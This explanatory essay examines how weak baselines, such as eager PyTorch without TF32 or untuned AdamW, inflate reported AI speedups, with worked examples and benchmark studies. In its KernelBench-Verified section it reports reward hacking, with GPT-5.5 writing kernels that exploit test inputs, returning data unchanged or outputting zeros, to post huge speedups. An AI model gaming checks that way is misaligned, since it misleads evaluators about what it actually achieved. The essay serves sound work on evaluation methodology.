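# How the choice of baseline comparator distorts measured AI capability gains

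## What a baseline comparator is and how it changes a result

A baseline comparator, or baseline, is what an AI result is compared against. It can be a program, a method, a record, a person or a past trend. Claims such as "three times faster" or "better than human experts" have no meaning without one, and the people who test an AI system usually choose it. Two teams can carefully test the same system on the same task and still report very different gains because they chose different baselines.

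Suppose an AI system writes a program that totals a retailer's sales records for each shop, and the program takes 5 seconds. A script that an employee wrote in a hurry years ago does the same job in 60 seconds, and a free library that specialists have tuned for this kind of work takes 6. No program could finish in less than 1 second, because the computer needs that long to read the records from memory. The AI's program is therefore 12 times faster than the script and 1.2 times faster than the library, but it takes five times as long as the hardware minimum. All three comparisons are accurate, though a press release would probably lead with the first.

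### The ratio identity

Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new program's running time. The new program is faster than the baseline if the speedup is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The baseline gap is the ratio by which the strong baseline outperforms the weak one. Here, the gap between the library and the script is 60 / 6 = 10.

The three quantities fit together by simple cancellation. Write T for a running time:

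T(weak) / T(new) = [T(strong) / T(new)] × [T(weak) / T(strong)]

T(strong) appears once above a line and once below it, and drops out. In words:

gain over the weak baseline = gain over the strong baseline × baseline gap

For the sales program, 12 = 1.2 × 10. Anyone who knows the claimed gain and the gap can work backwards by dividing.

That division sometimes turns a gain into a loss. Suppose another AI-written program takes 40 seconds where the existing one takes 60, a speedup of 1.5. Changing one setting in the existing program then cuts its time to 30 seconds. The baseline gap is 60 / 30 = 2, and the corrected speedup is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the AI's program takes a third longer than the existing one with the new setting. A claimed gain becomes a loss whenever it is smaller than the baseline gap.

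The gap depends only on the running times of the two baselines, so outsiders can correct a published speedup by timing both, without access to the AI system. A weak baseline also inflates every AI system's result on a given task by the same factor, which preserves their ranking but overstates the size of each gain. The correction requires both baselines to do the same job on the same inputs and the same machine, since a gap of 10 on one computer may be a gap of 4 on another.

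Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a rough way to divide the gain between its factors. The logarithm of 10 is about 93% of the logarithm of 12, so in the first example nearly all of the twelvefold gain arises because the script was slow. The identity also holds for money, number of experiments, error rates and anything else that people compare by dividing.

### Averages over many tasks

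Most tests of AI systems contain many tasks, so evaluators have to combine the speedups into one figure. They usually use the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n ratios. Suppose an AI's program is 4 times faster than the baseline on one task and 4 times slower on another. The arithmetic mean of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125, which looks like a doubling of speed, whereas the geometric mean is exactly 1. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of the speed of AI-written bug fixes, uses the geometric mean because the conclusion stays the same whichever side is treated as the baseline.

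The ratio identity also holds for the geometric mean. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) explains that the geometric mean of the speedups equals the ratio of the two programs' geometric-mean running times, so a new baseline changes only one of those two running times. Other averages lack this property, and Nematallah (2026) warns in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* that with them the choice of baseline can distort even the ranking of the systems under test.

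Changing the baseline can reverse which of two programs has the higher average speedup, even when neither program changes. Program P takes 2 seconds on one task and 8 on another, while program Q takes 4 seconds on each. Against a baseline that takes 8 seconds on each task, P's speedups are 4 and 1, with an arithmetic mean of 2.5, and Q's are 2 and 2, with a mean of 2. Against a baseline that takes 4 seconds on the first task and 16 on the second, P's speedups are 2 and 2 and Q's are 1 and 4, so Q has the higher mean, 2.5 to 2. The geometric mean is 2 for both programs against either baseline.

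The geometric mean is still the wrong average for some purposes. Hoefler (2017), in slides on benchmarking, describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that makes three test programs 20% faster and a fourth 20% slower. The arithmetic mean shows a 10% improvement and the geometric mean 8%. But the fourth program runs much longer than the others, so the whole set takes 10% longer than before. According to Nematallah, the geometric mean suits cases where a given relative change matters equally on every task. For someone who pays for total computing time, the sum of the running times is the better measure.

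### Headroom

Headroom is how much a baseline can be improved before it hits a known limit. For computer programs, engineers can often calculate that limit. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of programming problems for NVIDIA chips, divides the number of arithmetic operations a task requires by the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, and the number of bytes the task must move by the peak rate of memory traffic. The larger of the two times is the limit on how fast the program can run.

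As a ratio, the headroom is 60 over the employee's script and 6 over the library. A program's speedup cannot exceed the headroom over its baseline, so a slower baseline allows a larger speedup. Dividing the speedup by the headroom cancels out the baseline. Both 12 / 60 and 1.2 / 6 equal 0.2, so the AI's program runs at 20% of the speed the hardware allows. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), another test of AI-written code, concludes that a speedup above 1 is evidence of headroom in the reference program and does not mean that the AI is near the limit.

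Comparing results with a theoretical limit would avoid the problem of choosing a baseline, but the limit isn't always known. It is known for some computing tasks, though the calculated limit may be better than any real chip can reach, for instance because the chip slows down when it gets hot. Nobody has a comparable limit for writing a legal brief or fixing a bug.

### Percentages and ratios

Many tests report percentages, which respond less consistently to a change of baseline. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores an AI's program by the share of the baseline's running time that it saves, so a speedup of 2 earns 0.5, a speedup of 10 earns 0.9 and a speedup of 100 earns 0.99. On that scale, the sales program saves 92% of the time against the script but only 17% against the library. Suppose that in a different task with the same baseline gap of 10, the AI's program is 120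 times faster than the weak baseline and 12 times faster than the strong one. The ratio again falls tenfold, but the share of time saved falls only from 99% to 92%.

The score is one minus the share of running time that remains, and the baseline gap multiplies that remaining share. A poor baseline therefore barely changes the score when gains are very large, but changes it greatly when they are modest. The score can also hide slowdowns. Liu and colleagues give zero to any program that is no faster than the baseline, so the 40-second program from earlier would score 0.33 against the old setting and 0 against the new one, even though it takes a third longer to run than the new baseline.

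Another common percentage is the share of tasks on which the AI beats the baseline. If the baseline gap is 2 on every task, switching to the stronger baseline halves every speedup. A system with a speedup of 1.5 on every task then falls to 0.75, and its share drops from 100% to 0%. A system with a speedup of 3 on every task falls to 1.5, so its share stays at 100%.

Test scores are usually compared by subtraction. If an AI system answers 90% of questions correctly, a group of students 60% and a group of specialists 85%, the system leads the students by 30 points and the specialists by 5. The two leads differ by 25 points because the specialists scored 25 points higher than the students.

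### What makes a baseline weak

A baseline is weak if a better alternative was available at the time and would have taken little extra effort to use. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) uses a shorter definition, calling a baseline weak if the comparison underestimates its performance. The first definition is stricter about which baselines count as weak, because something better than any given baseline nearly always turns up eventually.

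A new method should count as better than its baseline only if it does the same job better. McGreivy and Hakim, who work on numerical solvers for physics equations, ask for comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a solver can usually trade one for the other. If a solver takes 100 seconds on a fine setting and 1 second on a coarse one, a comparison that ignores the lost accuracy would report a 100-fold speedup even though the solver is the same.

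"Available at the time" means that a comparison isn't judged against baselines released later. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written code for Huawei's Ascend chips, describes how a program that was twice as fast as last quarter's reference software may be only 1.4 times as fast as the software that replaced it, even though the program hasn't changed. The first comparison was fair but is now out of date, so the speedup needs to be measured again before anyone repeats the figure.

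"Little extra cost" is the loosest condition. Changing a setting takes minutes, but rewriting a library by hand could take a specialist months, which is too much to reasonably require before every measurement. One sensible yardstick is the effort that went into the new method. A team that spent three weeks refining its AI system can reasonably spend a day improving the baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training AI systems by trial and reward, calls a baseline strong if its tuning (adjusting its settings to the task before measuring it) received at least as much care and computing as the new method's.

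The baseline is harder to choose when a better method existed but few people used it. Suppose a research group had published a routine for totalling records three years before the AI wrote its program. The routine takes 4 seconds, and only a dozen people ever downloaded it. The AI's program scores 0.8 against this routine. The library, which had looked like the strong baseline, is now the weak one, and the baseline gap between it and the routine is 1.5.

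The library was a weak baseline if the routine came with code that runs after an afternoon's work, but not if the group published only a description that would take months to turn into a working program. It doesn't matter that nearly everyone used the library, because popularity plays no part in the definition. The effort of finding the routine also counts, but it is harder to judge. McGreivy and Hakim point out that choosing the right algorithm takes expertise and effort, and that even researchers with years of experience can find it hard to predict which method will be fastest. An outsider could search in good faith and miss the routine. A fair estimate of the search effort, though, is the effort of asking somebody who works on the problem, which is often one email. The library is still a fair comparison for the narrower claim that most current users would save a sixth of their running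 time by switching to the AI's program.

### Other faults that inflate a result

A weak baseline is easy to confuse with other kinds of bad measurement, which have different remedies. Heiser's *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a catalogue of malpractice in measuring computer systems, lists improper baselines separately from selective benchmarking and from calibrating a system on the same data later used to evaluate it.

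One such fault is a test that can be cheated. Suppose the test files for the sales program always have the same totals. A program that prints those totals without reading any records will pass almost instantly and show an enormous speedup over the library. Using a faster library as the baseline would not fix this, and the testers need new files.

Test data seen in training is a different problem from a weak baseline. An AI system may get 95% on an exam because the questions and answers were already on the web when its developers collected their training text. Even if the people it outscored were the best in their field, the comparison would be worthless until the examiners wrote new questions.

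Reporting only successes can also exaggerate a system's gains, even if each published comparison is fair. For example, a team might test its system on 20 tasks, see gains on 3 and publish only those 3. McGreivy and Hakim distinguish weak baselines, which make published results too positive, from reporting biases, which keep negative results out of print. Both can affect the same claim, and dividing by the baseline gap then still leaves a number that is too high.

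### The kinds of baseline

Claims about AI use a fairly small set of baselines. One is software on its default settings, which matters most for AI-written GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. In machine learning research, the baseline is often a rival method that nobody tuned for the task. Scientific papers may use an outdated solver, or leave out a simple heuristic (a rule of thumb) that would have done as well. In mathematics and algorithm design, the baseline is usually the best known result, which may be hard to beat or may be a record that few people have tried to beat. Software engineering tests tend to measure improvement over the code the AI was given. Studies of AI at work compare people with access to an AI system to people doing the same work without one. Some tests compare AI with human baseliners, people recruited to do the same tasks, whose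 results depend on their skill, their time limit and the tools they are allowed.

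## Default software settings as the baseline: AI-written GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so faster kernels make them cheaper to run. Writing a kernel takes scarce expertise, but checking one is fairly easy because a tester can run it alongside an existing program and compare the outputs and times. That makes kernel writing a convenient test for AI systems. The existing program normally comes from PyTorch, the free library researchers use to build most AI models, and its speed depends on settings that a tester can change with a line of code.

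### Eager execution and torch.compile

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, which carries out one operation at a time, usually with a separate kernel for each. Every kernel writes its result to the GPU's main memory for the next one to read. Suppose a program doubles every number in a large table, adds 1 to each and then replaces negative numbers with zero. Eager PyTorch reads and writes the table three times. Moving the data takes far longer than the arithmetic, so a single kernel doing all three steps in one pass would take about a third of the time.

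Engineers call this fusion, and PyTorch's torch.compile feature does it automatically. The user adds one call to the program, PyTorch records the sequence of operations, and its compiler writes new kernels that combine neighbouring steps. In *Are you using the right baseline for your kernel benchmarks?*, Pramodith B, a kernel engineer, argues that compiled code is the realistic baseline for anyone who claims a faster kernel, because it is so easy to get. An AI system that fuses operations well may still only match what a user could get from torch.compile in a minute.

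### KernelBench

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, published what has become the standard test of AI-written kernels. It has 250 tasks, each of which gives the AI system a PyTorch program and asks for a faster one with the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete models, such as the image classifier AlexNet. The test checks each new program on five random inputs and then times it. The score is

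fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks)

so fast_1 is the share of tasks on which the AI system beat the baseline, and fast_0 is simply the share it got right.

In February 2025, the models beat the main baseline, eager PyTorch, on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the same kernels with torch.compile in its default mode. This was expected to be the stronger baseline, but DeepSeek R1 beat it more often on the Level 1 tasks, on 38% of them compared with 12% for eager PyTorch. Compiled code carries a small fixed overhead every time it runs, and on very short tasks this outweighed any time the compiler had saved.

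The tasks were part of the problem. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision of the benchmark, explains that dozens of them ran for only a few microseconds, so the measured time was mostly the time needed to launch a kernel. The revision enlarged the Level 1 and Level 2 tasks until each took between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The revision also repaired many tasks with other faults, some of which the evaluation group METR had found when it re-ran the benchmark in 2025.

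### One changed setting and stricter tests

PyTorch normally does its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, in which 23 bits hold the digits. NVIDIA's GPUs since 2020 can also multiply matrices in a format called TF32, which, as *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) points out, cuts those 23 bits to 10. TF32 multiplications run on Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and this can make a large multiplication up to eight times faster. KernelBench's baseline does not use TF32, although one line of code would turn it on.

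Zhang, Yu and colleagues (July 2026) switched the setting on in *KernelBench-Verified*. They gave the KernelBench tasks to seven models: GPT-5.5, three versions of Claude, two of Gemini, and Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per task in a single turn, without feedback on how they ran, and only the fastest correct one counted. All the kernels ran on NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

The study also made the correctness tests stricter. The original test inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1, and some models' kernels relied on this. GPT-5.5's kernel for the ReLU task checked whether the input had the same dimensions as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. That gives the right answer when no number is negative, and the kernel scored a speedup of 374. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran every kernel on three other versions of the inputs: three times larger, a hundred times smaller,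 and with the signs reversed. A kernel that failed on any version no longer counted.

GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43 under the original rules and 0.88 under the new ones. Under the new rules, the other six ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, and no model averaged above 1 at any of the three levels.

At Level 2, the baseline accounts for about 95% of the fall in GPT-5.5's average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Switching on TF32 in the baseline, with nothing else changed, lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, which implies a baseline gap of about 1.9 (1.67 / 0.88). The stricter tests then lowered it to 0.85. The tests mattered more at Level 1 than at Level 2, cutting the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before TF32 lowered it to 0.90. Many Level 1 tasks contain no matrix multiplication, so TF32 doesn't speed them up, and they are also the easiest to cheat on.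 The ReLU kernel alone would raise the geometric mean of 100 tasks by about 6%, since the hundredth root of 374 is 1.06.

Three Level 2 tasks had a different fault, in that their correct output was zero whatever the input. GPT-5.5 exploited this by returning zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Zhang and colleagues dropped these tasks from the study. If they had kept them, GPT-5.5's final Level 2 average would have been about 0.98 instead of 0.85, and no change of baseline would have exposed the problem.

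GPT-5.5 beat the new baseline on 53% of all tasks, and on 65% at Level 2, but its average speedup was below 1 because its losses were larger than its wins. Some of the wins were big, including one on GELU, a function that AI models apply to every number in a table. Eager PyTorch runs seven kernels in a row for this task, which TF32 doesn't affect, and GPT-5.5 replaced them with a single kernel that was 8.5 times faster.

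### The precision objection

TF32 is faster because it keeps fewer digits, so the faster baseline may not do quite the same job. Zhang and colleagues reply that the loss of accuracy is negligible for neural networks and that practitioners actually run PyTorch this way. But the AI's kernels had to match the full-precision answer to within about one part in a thousand, and the faster baseline may not always do so. Poddar and colleagues warn their own AI agents in a prompt that TF32 errors exceed that tolerance in large multiplications. That warning is not a measurement, and several TF32 kernels passed the checks in *KernelOPT*. Still, the baseline should be run through the same accuracy test as the kernels.

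The timing comparison is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the baseline's running times without having the models generate new kernels. They concede that this penalises a model for leaving its multiplications to NVIDIA's library. A kernel that kept the full precision of the program the model was given could therefore be slower than a lower-precision baseline.

To separate the effect of numerical precision from the models' skill, they repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses Tensor Cores by default. Both sides then work in the same format, so the setting that had handicapped the old baseline no longer matters. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 at Level 2 and 1.12 at Level 3, but only 0.90 at Level 1. Five of the seven models averaged above 1 at Level 2. So the models could beat eager PyTorch at the same precision when there were operations to fuse, which the headline figure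 of 0.88 doesn't show.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic. In one Level 2 task, a matrix multiplication takes about 0.8 milliseconds in TF32 and the four steps after it take 0.15. In BF16 the multiplication takes only 0.4, so fusing the other steps saves a larger share of the total. This explanation is sound, but it can't account for the size of the effect. If fusion made those four steps free, the speedup would be 1.19 in TF32 and 1.38 in BF16. The measured speedups were 0.21 and 1.70. The TF32 kernel was almost five times slower than the baseline and must have lost most of that time in the multiplication itself. Running the multiplication at full precision would explain the loss. If that happened often, the 0.88 figure is partly a comparison between two precisions.

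The accuracy threshold also affects the result. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises GPT-5.5's Level 1 average from 0.90 to 1.25, because the stricter test excludes 16 tasks on which its kernels tended to be slow. Its averages at Levels 2 and 3 barely change. The finding that the models fail to beat TF32 PyTorch is therefore more robust for sequences of operations and whole models than for single operations.

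### How much faster compiled code is

All of these comparisons used eager PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues left out torch.compile because it fails on some programs and because they wanted to correct the existing test without replacing it. They expected that including it would have made the models look worse at Levels 2 and 3. Poddar and colleagues found that on an H200, compiled PyTorch was 1.22 times as fast as eager at Level 1, 1.56 times at Level 2 and 1.43 times at Level 3. Dividing GPT-5.5's BF16 speedup of 1.63 by the Level 2 figure leaves a speedup of about 1.04 over compiled PyTorch. This estimate is rough because the two figures use different number formats. Fusion saves more in BF16, so compiled PyTorch's lead over eager is probably larger in that format and the remaining gain smaller.

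*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same models against both baselines. At Level 2, 28.6% of GPT-5's attempts were correct and at least 1.2 times faster than eager PyTorch, but only 3.6% met the same standard against torch.compile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 26.7% to 3.0%, and the paper's own 14-billion-parameter model, trained for this task, fell from 25.6% to 1.9%. GPT-5's drop is about what one would expect from the 1.56-fold speed gap between the baselines. To be 1.2 times faster than compiled code, a kernel has to be nearly 1.9 times faster than eager code. Most of GPT-5's gains were smaller than that, and only 3.0% of its attempts were at least twice as fast as eager code.

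Some of those small gains came from what Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization, in which a model rewrites one trivial step, leaves everything else to PyTorch, and gets code that runs slightly faster. In one case the AI-written kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time, compared with 86% for the AI-written kernels in a properly fused version of the task. Both versions count as gains against an eager baseline, but compiled code is usually faster than the version with the trivial change.

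Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an AI-written kernel for layer normalization, a step that rescales a model's intermediate values. On an H100, the kernel ran 12.52 times faster than eager PyTorch but at only 0.18 times the speed of compiled PyTorch, which means the compiled baseline was about 70 times faster than the eager one. Another of their kernels ran at 0.91 times the speed of eager PyTorch but 24.87 times faster than compiled PyTorch.

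### Choosing a compiler mode

A comparison with torch.compile is still ambiguous, because torch.compile has four modes. The default mode fuses operations without searching long for the best version. Reduce-overhead adds CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernel launches so that the GPU can replay them with a single launch. Max-autotune also uses CUDA graphs, and it tries alternative kernels for the heavy operations. Max-autotune-no-cudagraphs runs the same trials without CUDA graphs.

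Pramodith B timed eager PyTorch and all four torch.compile modes on 41 workloads on an H100. Max-autotune-no-cudagraphs was fastest on 25 workloads, the default mode on 14, and plain max-autotune and eager on one each. On the 18 workloads with the small inputs typical of a chatbot producing one word at a time, both modes that use CUDA graphs were slower on average than eager. Replaying a CUDA graph takes about 0.02 milliseconds, which is worthwhile when a program launches many kernels but not when a tester times a single one. A tester who assumes from its name that max-autotune is the strongest baseline may therefore choose a weak one.

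*AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports timings that show how much the choice of baseline can matter. In the system it describes, an AI agent edits a kernel, tests it and keeps the change if it helps. The timings are for the kernels the agent starts from, so they don't measure the quality of its edits, but they include both eager PyTorch and max-autotune on an H100. The last column below divides the faster baseline's time by the starting kernel's time.

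| Task | Eager (µs) | Max-autotune (µs) | New kernel (µs) | Speedup over eager | Speedup over max-autotune | Speedup over the faster one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 8,192 × 8,192 | 60.7 | 185.2 | 62.2 | 0.98 | 2.98 | 0.98 |
| Matrix multiplication, size 2,048 | 28.1 | 101.2 | 65.3 | 0.43 | 1.55 | 0.43 |
| Softmax, 8,192 × 8,192 | 270.4 | 330.0 | 95.9 | 2.82 | 3.44 | 2.82 |
| RMS normalization, 8,192 × 8,192 | 509.6 | 272.1 | 96.3 | 5.29 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
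| Rotary embedding, length 4,096 | 394.9 | 136.0 | 223.0 | 1.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Jaber and Jaber report that their kernels beat max-autotune on 12 of the 16 configurations they list. The kernels beat both max-autotune and eager on 9. Over all 16, the geometric mean speedup is 1.84 against max-autotune, 1.45 against eager, and 1.17 against whichever of the two was faster on each configuration.

Using the fastest of several modes on each task gives a baseline at least as strict as using any single mode. It also takes little work, since each mode is one argument in a function call. Choosing the minimum of several noisy timings slightly flatters the baseline, but AI systems routinely submit the fastest of many attempts, so their timings benefit from noise in the same way. The 1.17 figure may still be too high, because the comparison left out the two modes that were fastest most often in Pramodith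 B's tests.

### Large gains over compiled code

Systems that search for a long time do better than models that answer once. The agents in *KernelOPT* write kernels, profile them and revise them, and the full run on KernelBench took about 1,100 GPU-hours. Against torch.compile with autotuning, they reached geometric mean speedups of 1.40× at Level 1, 1.15× at Level 2 and 1.07× at Level 3. These are real improvements over a fairly strong baseline, but only 70 of the 250 tasks improved by more than 3%, and the median speedup is 1.01× or less at every level. The largest speedup, 88.63×, came from a task that multiplies by a diagonal matrix, where the agents replaced the multiplication with a simple scaling of rows.

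Numerical precision also skews the comparison, this time in the AI's favour. In 17 of those 70 tasks, the new kernel used a less precise format for its multiplications or left the choice to a default. When Poddar and colleagues counted those 17 as no gain, the averages fell to 1.14, 1.07 and 1.04. This probably understates the gain, because some of those kernels had other improvements, but nobody has timed them at matched precision.

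*AlphaLab* (2026), another agent system, reports much larger average speedups over torch.compile, 5.17x with GPT-5.2 and 4.63x with Claude Opus. These averages cover only the 54 tasks that both models solved, out of 200 at Levels 1 and 2. That makes the comparison between the two models fair, but it is less useful for judging how much either would gain on a typical task, since the harder tasks are more likely to have been left out.

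The largest recent claim comes from Amazon. In November 2026, the kernels from *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) were 11.2 times faster than torch.compile in its default mode. *CompoundingKernel* ran more than a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at once, each trying a change to a kernel, and archived every correct attempt so that later sessions could build on it. The tasks were the 235 problems of *SOL-ExecBench*, which Lin and colleagues drew from 124 AI models. Many involve fused or low-precision operations on NVIDIA's B200 chip, for which the standard libraries don't yet have fast kernels.

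Qu and colleagues do not treat the 11.2-fold speedup over torch.compile as their main result. *SOL-ExecBench* has its own baseline, a version of each PyTorch program that NVIDIA has optimized, and the same kernels were 4.47 times faster than that baseline. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.5, which Qu and colleagues split into 1.19 for clock speed, since their GPUs ran faster than the benchmark's, and 2.11 for the weaker baseline. The clock-speed factor is debatable because they timed both the kernels and torch.compile on their own machines, so a faster clock would cancel out if it helped both equally. The weaker baseline therefore accounts for a factor of between 2.1 and 2.5.

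Either way, most people would call a speedup of 4.47 large. At Level 2 of KernelBench, a baseline gap of about 1.9 turned GPT-5.5's gain into a loss. Here the gap was wider, but the initial gain was so much larger that some of it remained. On the 209 problems for which the benchmark's site published timings, the geometric mean was 4.40, the median was 3.78, and only two kernels were slower than the baseline, so the average doesn't depend on a few outliers. Differences in the model, the chip, the tasks and above all the amount of searching could explain the contrast with *KernelBench-Verified*.

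Two doubts remain about the 4.47 figure. NVIDIA has published the running times of its baseline but not the code, so outsiders can't test how much further a specialist could have improved it. Companies that serve AI models also already use tuned library kernels instead of ordinary PyTorch. Qu and colleagues expect a smaller gain when they put their kernels into such a system, which they have not yet done.

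### Scoring against the hardware limit

Another response to the baseline problem is to compare kernels with the hardware limit, which engineers call the speed of light. Stanford Scaling Intelligence calculates this limit for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The multiplication needs about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes a second. The limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, something is wrong with the kernel or the measurement, which a comparison with a software baseline could not establish.

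The limit depends on what the calculation assumes. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that computes it for *SOL-ExecBench*. In its worked example, a program multiplies by one matrix and then by another. If the intermediate result has to travel to main memory and back, the program moves 2.03 megabytes and needs at least 1.00 microsecond. Fusing the two steps reduces this to 0.99 megabytes and 0.82 microseconds. Allowing for the limited size of the chip's fast internal memory raises the limits, by a factor of about 2 in tests on KernelBench. A kernel running at half the theoretical speed may therefore have very little left to gain.

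*SOL-ExecBench* turns the limit into a score. Write T for a running time:

score = [T(baseline) − T(limit)] / {[T(new) − T(limit)] + [T(baseline) − T(limit)]}

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Lin and colleagues present this scoring as a way to avoid the problem of software baselines that keep changing.

But the formula still includes the baseline. The sales program from the previous section takes 5 seconds, and the hardware minimum is 1 second. It scores 59 / (4 + 59), or 0.94, with the 60-second script as the baseline and 5 / (4 + 5), or 0.56, with the 6-second library, even though it is equally far from the limit in both cases. A slow baseline inflates this score just as it inflates a speedup, although the score can't exceed 1 unless a kernel beats the limit.

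The results of Qu and colleagues show this effect. Their kernels averaged a higher score on the low-precision problems (0.91) than on the single operations (0.82), mainly because the low-precision baseline was so slow. By their figures, a perfect kernel would be about 38 times faster than the baseline on the low-precision problems, and theirs were 9.19 times faster, or roughly 24% of full speed. On the single operations, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times faster than the baseline, and theirs were 4.04 times faster, or roughly 40% of full speed. The slow baseline doesn't distort these percentages. The score still ranks competing kernels correctly on any one problem, as long as everyone uses the same release of the benchmark.

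A hardware limit also applies only to a particular way of doing the calculation. Huang and colleagues' tool counts the operations in the PyTorch program it receives. If that program multiplies by a diagonal matrix as if it were a full matrix, the limit includes the wasted multiplications, and a kernel that just scales the rows could beat the limit without cheating. A kernel could also do so by using a faster number format than the one used to calculate the limit. A result beyond the limit might mean that the AI system cheated, gave up some precision, or found a better algorithm, and somebody has to read the code to find out which.

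## Untuned rival methods as the baseline: machine learning research

Strengthening the kernel baseline took one line of code, because engineers already knew which setting was faster. Machine learning methods have settings, called hyperparameters, whose best values differ from task to task, so researchers must find them by trial and error. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's parameters. A rival method can therefore be a weak baseline because nobody tuned it, even if it is the right method and the code is correct.

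### How unequal tuning produces a win

Researchers can compare a tuned new method with an untuned rival without intending to mislead. A team spends months on its new method, trying dozens of settings and keeping the ones that help. It then runs a rival method for comparison, perhaps only once, with the default settings or those from the rival's original paper. The new method scores higher, and the team credits the whole difference to its idea, although some or all of it came from the tuning.

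Extra tries can make one method appear better than another even if the two are identical. Suppose a randomly chosen setting gives either method an accuracy between 70% and 80%, with every value in that range equally likely. The best of n tries then averages 70 + 10 × n / (n + 1) percent. A team that tries 19 settings of its own method can expect a best score of 79.5%, while a single try of the rival averages 75%. The team's method wins 19 times out of 20, with an average lead of 4.5 points. Four more tries would raise the rival's expected best score to 78.3% and cut the lead to 1.2 points. The early tries help most, so tuning the baseline even a little removes much of the bias.

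### Neural networks for search engines

In 2018 Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, criticised the "neural hype" in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. He discussed two recent papers whose neural networks had beaten weak baselines but did no better than a well-tuned older method. Lin and his colleagues tested this argument on a larger scale in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019). They collected 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on the same set of searches, taken from a 2004 competition. A third of the papers used a baseline that scored below the competition's median entry. In 60% of the 109 papers, even the best result was worse than an older method achieved on its default settings, so these authors had chosen poor rivals as well as failing to tune them. The highest score in the collection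 dated from 2009.

Yang and colleagues then added five neural models to a tuned version of the older method, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. The paper that introduced DRMM had reported that it raised average precision, a standard measure of search quality, from 0.255 to 0.279. DRMM raised the tuned baseline from 0.303 to 0.315, a gain about half as large.

### Training optimizers

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each step of training. Most developers of large language models have used one called AdamW, and a faster replacement would cut the cost of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten papers that claim speedups over AdamW, including eight that claim a 2× speedup.

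Several of those papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which is enough to cancel a claimed twofold speedup.

To compare the optimizers fairly, the researchers tuned AdamW and ten rivals by the same procedure. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the model's loss (its prediction error) by more than a fixed amount, and stopped when no change did. Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair, because Lion, one of the rivals, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

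They measured speedup in training data:

speedup = (text AdamW needs to reach a given loss) / (text the new optimizer needs to reach it)

After equal tuning, no optimizer exceeded a 1.4-fold saving in data. The best group, which includes Muon and SOAP, treats each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. These optimizers reached about 1.3 on models with up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, models trained with Muon scored no higher on a set of standard tests than those trained with AdamW, averaging 66.98% against AdamW's 67.15%. The matrix calculations can also add up to 10% to the computation in each step, which would offset most of a 1.1-fold saving in data.

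SOAP's developers tuned AdamW separately for their original paper and claimed a 1.4× speedup. Wen and colleagues report that this claim came closest to their own measurements, which is good evidence that poor tuning caused much of the exaggeration elsewhere.

### The dispute over model size

The finding that the gains shrink as models grow is less secure. Wen and colleagues tuned the optimizers directly on models of up to 520 million parameters, but for the 1.2-billion-parameter models they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs. They checked those predictions with a full round of tuning only for AdamW, so the new optimizers may have been poorly tuned at the largest size.

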